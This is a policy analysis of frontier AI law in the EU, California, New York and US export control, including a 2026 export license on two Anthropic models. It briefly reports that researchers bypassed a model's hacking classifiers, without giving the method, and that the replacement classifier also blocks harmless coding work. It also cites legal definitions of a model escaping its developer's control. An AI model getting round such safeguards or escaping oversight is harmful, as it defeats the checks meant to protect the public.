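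Companies that build products on Chinese weights don't normally take on the developer's duties. Under the guidelines, they become the provider only if they modify the model heavily or if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. A Chinese developer could therefore avoid these duties by barring European use, but doing so would shift them to its European customers and give those customers a good reason to choose another model.

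The AI Office has more leverage over some Chinese developers than others. Alibaba could lose its cloud business and large customers in Europe, while a company that only publishes weights has much less at stake. When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, Italy banned it within 72 hours under privacy law, but people could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face. CEPS therefore proposes imposing legal duties on the platforms that distribute models. That might keep a noncompliant model away from companies like Siemens, which want a lawful source, but someone planning an attack could still get a copy elsewhere.

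## California and New York: laws for large developers

In the United States, the closest equivalents to the AI Act's duties for model developers are state laws. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill also by Wiener, and New York has since adopted a close copy. The dispute over open weights was mostly about SB 1047, which would have made developers partly responsible for what other people did with their models.

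### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that only a new statute could have changed the $100 million floor.

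Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It didn't include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so the standard would have risen as the industry improved.

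Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer itself judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and its signed statement of compliance was due within 30 days after release. An outside auditor would check its compliance every year, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

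If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million in training compute, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which might have blocked a release if the state learned of the danger in time.

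The final version of SB 1047 did not create a license. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, says the same of an earlier version, but with less justification. Under the committee's amendments, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. An auditor could have blocked a release by doing nothing, so the certificate would have worked like a license issued by a private company. The final bill had only the annual audit, which didn't hold up a release.

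### The dispute over shutdown and modified copies

Developers could not lawfully publish weights if a law required them to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. In a letter the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the shutdown requirement and liability for what other people do with a model would impede developers' "ability to open-source their models".

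The version that the Chamber criticized was badly drafted. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies on machines controlled by the original developer or by anyone who operated a large computing cluster. This didn't cover every private computer, but it could have covered those of a cloud company whose customer was running downloaded weights. The draft made an exception for models obtained under a license "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated, apparently to describe standard open-source software licenses. The Chamber reasonably called the exclusions too hard to interpret.

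The committee rewrote the definition of a shutdown to exclude copies, modified or not, that the developer did not control. Its draft still listed "a covered model" without that limit, which later amendments added. Under the final bill, a developer had to be able to stop its training runs and the copies it controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the requirement the same way. A developer that released open weights could have met this requirement.

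The amendments did less to address liability. The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, even if it didn't control them. Someone who fine-tuned a model beyond the compute and cost limits became the developer of the new version. For a model just over the main threshold, the compute limit was about 30 percent of the original training compute, close to the one-third threshold in the European Commission's guidelines.

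The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of modifications. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI also said that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens:

13 trillion ÷ 200,000 = 65 million

A customer could therefore change the model's behavior using one 65-millionth of the original amount of training data, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the result. The committee responded by letting the state adjust the threshold later. The duty also became easier to meet, because the June version required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, while the final bill required only reasonable care.

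The final text also counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it treated a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for less than that as neither a derivative nor a covered model. This looks like a drafting mistake, because developers still had to explain in their safety protocols how they tested for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

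The bill's ban on releasing dangerous models would have been the main obstacle for open-weight developers. The developer of a closed model could rely on its safeguards to reduce the risk to a reasonable level, but a publisher of weights could not. If two models could both help a novice make a pathogen, releasing the closed one might be legal when releasing the open one was not. The bill applied the same standard to two kinds of release with different risks, though opponents called this unworkable. The ban would not yet have affected Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with less than 40% of the threshold compute.

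### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone. He did not mention open-source models.

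The first objection supports covering more models, while the second supports reducing the requirements on those already covered. Senator Wiener complained about this in a statement from his office. He added that nobody can enforce the companies' voluntary promises, which in his view seldom serve the public well.

### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after the veto. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and drops the $100 million cost floor. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

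| Duties for every frontier developer | Further duties for large ones |
|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model, covering basics such as its intended uses and any restrictions | Add summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year |
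| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Give those staff an anonymous way to report inside the company |

The safety framework describes how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, and uses outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

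A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. But the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer can limit its obligations by committing to less in the framework. It can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Nobody has to approve a model, and the developer can publish its report at the same moment as the model. SB 53 has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is:

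$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 percent

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, and a company might commit several. But the penalty for each is at most a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving a $100 million model.

### How New York's bill became a near copy

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. That version was much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that pressure from the technology industry weakened the requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

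Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the New York versions with SB 53. The table adds SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Anyone who trains a covered model | Developers that spent over $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in all | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
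| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 10%, then 30% of compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendments also removed whistleblower protections, which SB 53 includes, and a clause covering models distilled from a frontier model. That clause could have covered a small open-weight model distilled from a much larger one. Now a distilled model is covered only if it passes the compute threshold itself.

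New York added one requirement that looks like a license. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The developer does not need to wait for approval. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and must be renewed at least every two years. Unlike Hadfield's proposed registry, it does not give officials information about the models themselves.

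New York's regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules, including for "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it could add to developers' duties without another vote in the legislature. California's law grants no similar power.

### Open weights under both laws

Neither law exempts open-weight models. New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research, and a public-private research consortium called Empire AI, whether or not they publish weights. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights meets that definition, so the release report is due when the weights go online.

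Most open-weight developers avoid the main duties for other reasons. Many of their models fall below the state laws' compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations in its main training run, less than a tenth of the threshold. A startup that crossed the threshold would still be exempt from the framework and risk-assessment duties until its revenue passed $500 million. It would have to publish the basic report and report incidents, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers.

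Meta's revenue is hundreds of times the threshold, so if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and published the weights, it would have the same duties as OpenAI. Alibaba couldn't avoid those duties by moving its Qwen models into a small subsidiary, because affiliates' revenue counts too. Startups that keep their weights closed can also fall below the threshold. A company with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales is not "large", even if its model is the best in the world.

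Neither law covers most people who modify open weights. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes a downloaded model doesn't qualify. Unlike SB 1047, these laws don't require the original developer to take reasonable care over modified copies, although a large developer may have to consider them when it assesses the risks of release.

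Several duties are also lighter for an open-weight developer than they would have been under SB 1047. The framework has to cover security only for "unreleased" weights. In California, the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, which may never happen if the model is running on someone else's machine. Hochul said in her approval memo, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that when an unaffiliated party has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. The reporting section of the amended law doesn't repeat this, but a developer can hardly report what it has no way to learn.

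### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should go further in this direction and apply to companies based on their characteristics as companies, rather than on how they trained a particular model. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

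They first object to using training compute as a measure of danger. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, worked through problems before answering and did better when given more computing power to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Training compute is also becoming harder to count. A developer may restart a failed training run or use one model to generate training data for another, and two states could count the same work differently.

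A law based on dangerous capabilities would also give developers a reason not to look for them, because finding one would bring the model under regulation. This counts against the capability thresholds that Altman preferred in 2023. A threshold based on a company's spending avoids the problem, since spending doesn't depend on what the company's tests find.

Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to stop a foreign spy from stealing a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together to do what none could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory doesn't usually make that medicine more dangerous.

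That comparison works much better for closed models than for open ones. A company that runs a chatbot keeps making decisions that affect its users' safety. After a developer publishes a model's weights, little that it does affects the copies, so in this respect they are more like the medicine. Regulating the developer can still improve how it tests the model before publication and how it decides whether to publish.

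Ball and Ramakrishnan also oppose relying on laws about how people use AI. They discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. Its approach had spread to bills in at least a dozen states. HB 1709 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions such as hiring. As worded, it might have required a small business to have both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

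A company could try to escape a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. But they admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies too small to be covered. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

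Open weights make this objection stronger, because a small developer's model can reach as many people as a large one's. The objection is also less hypothetical than it was in 2025, because a startup, Moonshot AI, has since released the highly ranked Kimi K3. A law for large developers could fail to cover such a company at all. K3's ranking shows that a developer's size is an unreliable guide to what its models can do, though it doesn't show that K3 is dangerous.

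SB 53 combines the two approaches. It defines frontier developers by compute and assigns the main duties by revenue, but many of those duties concern the company's procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. Their spending threshold would be more likely than SB 53's revenue threshold to cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Neither threshold would answer Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that smaller models may be just as dangerous. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

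### The laws in December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. FPF's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York copied many of its definitions almost word for word. Federal preemption could block both laws, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names them as likely targets of a federal challenge.

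Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published its framework and release reports, but they can't see the incident reports or the summaries of internal risks, which both states exempt from their public-records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymized summaries of incidents in 2027, and New York's regulator must do so a year later. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027 on whether to change the compute and revenue thresholds, after considering the views of groups including the open-source community.

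## The export license imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a license. It used export law, which governs what people may send out of the United States. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. California and New York, by contrast, don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

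### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

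Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Accounts of what followed differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (as relayed in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and said it revealed no capability that other public models lacked.

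Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Export law defines a foreign person, roughly, as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement applied to many people living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

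The license requirement technically allowed American customers to keep using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide that night. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the license requirement until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

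In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. The classifier blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic promised government evaluators expanded access, before broad release, to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The evaluators could test both the models and their safeguards. Anthropic also agreed to tell officials about significant bypasses and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CyberScoop. No statute required Anthropic to obtain that approval before releasing a model.

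The June 12 requirement was a license in the strict sense, because it prohibited access until an official permitted it. It also worked as a stop order, because both models were already in use. An application would have been unlikely to succeed, since officials start from a "presumption of denial" under one of the regulations Lutnick cited. Commerce restored access by narrowing the requirement and then dropping it, so nobody learned how it would judge an application to export an AI model.

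### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, usually in private, that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. Commerce had never before used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

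Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817 of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The statute, reproduced on govinfo, requires the president to run a process, including a public comment period, in which several departments identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Commerce then controls exports of those technologies and may start with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

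This lets Commerce act quickly, but only on technology that the process has already identified. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A month later, a Commerce official testified that the June 12 letter hadn't gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one. The first ground looks weak unless the government had identified models like Fable 5 earlier.

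The other ground is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a license because there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The regulation lists specific agencies, such as Russia's GRU.

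Commerce has a better argument here. A model that finds and exploits software flaws would interest the GRU, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports the concern. The regulation also covers the risk of diversion, in which an item sent to one customer ends up with another. A Russian officer could pose as a Canadian to open an account, and Anthropic had just admitted that it couldn't reliably determine users' nationalities. But on this reasoning, almost any product sold online to anonymous customers could need a worldwide license. Mayer Brown calls a requirement that reaches every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, "without precedent".

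Both grounds let Commerce control only exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. If letting a foreigner use a model isn't an export, Commerce couldn't require a license for it on either ground, however serious the risk.

### Whether using a model is an export

Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back. The weights stay on the servers. Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, separates three things that Commerce might treat as the export:

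| Possible export | Whom a license would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Particular answers, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who get such answers | Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not kinds of answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

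Only the last of these fits what Lutnick ordered. For users abroad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sends them something the regulations control. For foreigners in the United States, it would have to rely on the "deemed exports" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to such a person counts as exporting it to their home country. A typical case is an engineer from India who studies a secret chip design in California.

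Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a prompt and an answer amount to a release. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release unless it reveals the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software without receiving the underlying technology or source code isn't an export. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, which are still on the BIS website.

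The House seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. This is only modest evidence, though, because legislators sometimes write bills to settle a doubt, and the House's view in 2026 doesn't determine what Congress meant in 2018.

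Commerce could reply that using a model does reveal its technology, through distillation. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers. The Harvard essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can do this with great effort, yet the regulations explicitly exclude object code from the rule on deemed exports. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, since the company regards distillation as a real problem. But distillation takes a great many queries, so the argument would support limits on bulk use by foreign laboratories much better than a ban on a single question from a Canadian lawyer.

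The theory about answers is more promising for the government in the long run. The regulations define technology partly as information for the development or use of other controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. Instructions for building such software might therefore count as technology, and a user clearly receives them. Rozenshtein thinks this reading arguably covers some of a model's outputs. But under this theory, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only as a precaution, assuming Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether they could.

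Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before Bloomberg had published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, found its legal backing "novel and uncertain". Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the simplest version of the government's case, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian technology with military uses that they exist to govern. That is a good reason for Congress to extend the law to remote use, but much weaker evidence that the law already covers it.

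### The lawsuit and the hearing

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on June 23. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and, The Next Web (2026) reported, signaled that it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

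It also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", like books and films, which the law on economic sanctions protects. According to the Harvard essay, the export regulations lack this protection. But section 4817 forbids Commerce to control technology that this protection covers, so the argument bears directly on Lutnick's first ground. No court has decided whether a chatbot's answers qualify.

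Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said the suit was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal left that question unanswered. Commerce could still send a similar letter, and the next company would have to file a new lawsuit, probably with its product already offline.

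Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order in July before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reported that Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about a call in which Amazon's chief executive had reportedly warned the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said. He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but outsiders can't tell whether this one was serious without the evaluation Kessler mentioned.

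The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. His complaint has particular force here because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the company was still fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable skills. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of hostility, but a public standard would have made it easier to check whether it did.

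Anthropic objected more to the procedure than to the government's power to restrict models. It repeated on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent statutory process. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases. In the meantime, he said, companies that ignore the voluntary path in the June 2 executive order know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

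### Published weights and the export regulations

The House members had also asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted. Anthropic's tests suggest that they did. Several weaker models matched everything Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, and one of them, Kimi K2.7, is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Fable 5 is more capable overall, and officials feared that a bypass might unlock far more than the report showed. But a foreign intelligence service could already download a model that did what the report described.

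The export regulations treat published material differently from a closed service. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as it stood in August 2026, unclassified technology or software isn't "subject to" the regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The Linux Foundation relies on this rule for open-source software, and its text doesn't exclude model weights.

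Some published material stays under the regulations, including certain encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Commerce added the rule for gun files in 2020, which shows it can bring a particular kind of published material back under control, but it hasn't done so for AI. A rule controlling published weights would also face the kind of First Amendment challenges that Daniel Bernstein raised over his encryption program in the 1990s.

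A developer's software license could also matter. Weights that anyone may download and pass on easily qualify under the rule. Meta's first LLaMA release probably would not have qualified, because Meta offered the model only to approved researchers rather than to the public. A model that anyone may download but not share might not qualify either. Weights can qualify under the export rule even if the developer charges money or limits commercial use, so the rule is broader in those respects than the European Union's exemption for open-source models.

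The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic itself might have used the rule, because Fable 5 was widely available. Anthropic has never published the weights, but the rule lists subscriptions open to anyone among the ways to publish. If Commerce insists that using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, Anthropic can answer that it had offered the model to the public through such subscriptions. The argument wouldn't work for Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, and Anthropic doesn't sell subscriptions in every country. Still, Commerce's broad theory of access could weaken its own case against Fable 5.

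Commerce's power to act before a developer uploads the weights is less clear. The exclusion covers technology that someone "has" made available, so read literally, it leaves unpublished weights subject to the regulations. On that reading, Commerce could send an "is informed" letter the day before a planned release and treat the upload as an export to the whole world. The developer would reply that the exclusion means little if the government can forbid the act that triggers it. Commerce has not tried this against an open-weight developer, so no court has had to choose between the two readings.

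### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce had already tried to control model weights through a published rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, mainly restricted exports of advanced chips. It also created a category for the weights of the most advanced closed models, because officials feared that these models could help foreign governments and terrorists with weapons or cyberattacks.

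Under the rule, a company needed a license to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that BIS would start from a presumption of denial. The rule also covered certain closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. It controlled the weights and not the service, so ordinary foreign customers could have kept using a closed model.

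Open-weight models were outside the rule altogether. They also affected how it treated closed ones. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a closed model was exempt if its training had taken less compute than that of the most advanced published model. The threshold was therefore:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the training compute of the most advanced published model

When the rule came out, Llama 3.1 405B was too small to exempt any closed model. But if a developer had published the weights of a leading model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company with a closed model at 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have needed a license for it. This is sensible, because restricting a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a better one.

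Compute was a poor way to apply that logic, because an efficiently trained model such as DeepSeek-V3 can outperform one trained with far more compute. Under this formula, publishing a very capable but efficiently trained model would leave the threshold unchanged, so the government would keep guarding closed models that were no better than the free one. An inefficiently trained open-weight model could also raise the threshold without being especially capable.

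Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that open weights were excluded because nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. That explains why Commerce would not control copies already in circulation, but it is a weaker reason for not regulating the decision to publish, which the developer still controls.

Companies never had to comply with the AI diffusion rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before its main compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes how BIS also told its officers not to enforce it. The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Thirteen months later, the administration imposed a stricter requirement on one company, Anthropic, which had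 no published threshold to plan around. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still publish technical criteria in a category it keeps for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know what concerns the government.

### The same order against an open-weight model

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights under a permissive software license on June 9, people around the world would have had three days to copy them by the evening of June 12. Section 744.22 covers only items that are subject to the export regulations, and published weights are not. Section 4817 wouldn't cover them either, because it requires Commerce to impose its controls under those same regulations. Lutnick might still have stopped Anthropic from serving the model to foreigners, but other companies could have offered it from their own servers.

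Amazon's discovery would also have mattered much less. Anthropic's classifiers run on its own servers, so the improved classifier would not have protected copies of the weights run elsewhere.

The license requirement applied to a model that its developer could monitor, repair and switch off, while the law as written would probably not have covered a published version. Published material is excluded for good reasons, above all the freedom to publish research. But lawmakers wrote the exclusion for documents and ordinary software, and under it the Commerce Department could restrict a dangerous open-weight model only before its weights were uploaded, if at all.

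Customers noticed another advantage of published weights. A business that runs them on its own machines keeps them even if the US government imposes a license requirement on the developer. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) reported that the shutdown had made companies, especially in Europe, wary of depending on American frontier models for anything essential, and that many more American businesses were talking about open-source models. About two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave these companies a stronger alternative.

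## The White House review of new models and its exemption for open weights

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models early. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but kept the text secret. People briefed on it say it does not cover open-weight models.

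### The order of June 2

In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that a White House order might give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. The order Trump signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on cooperation instead. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to produce a test and a framework.

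The test is a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and a model that scores above a threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The decision does not depend on training compute, the developer's size or whether the developer publishes the weights. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

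It is unclear how much developers will learn about the threshold. The order lets officials share assessments with them "as appropriate", while the White House's *Fact Sheet* describes a benchmark that companies may use to assess their own models.

Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is a covered frontier model. They can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

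Many news reports describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order counts them back from the release to trusted partners, and it doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, spent 12 days in a limited preview before news came that the government had cleared it. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then gave its partners 12, the government would first see the model:

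30 + 12 = 42 days before the public launch

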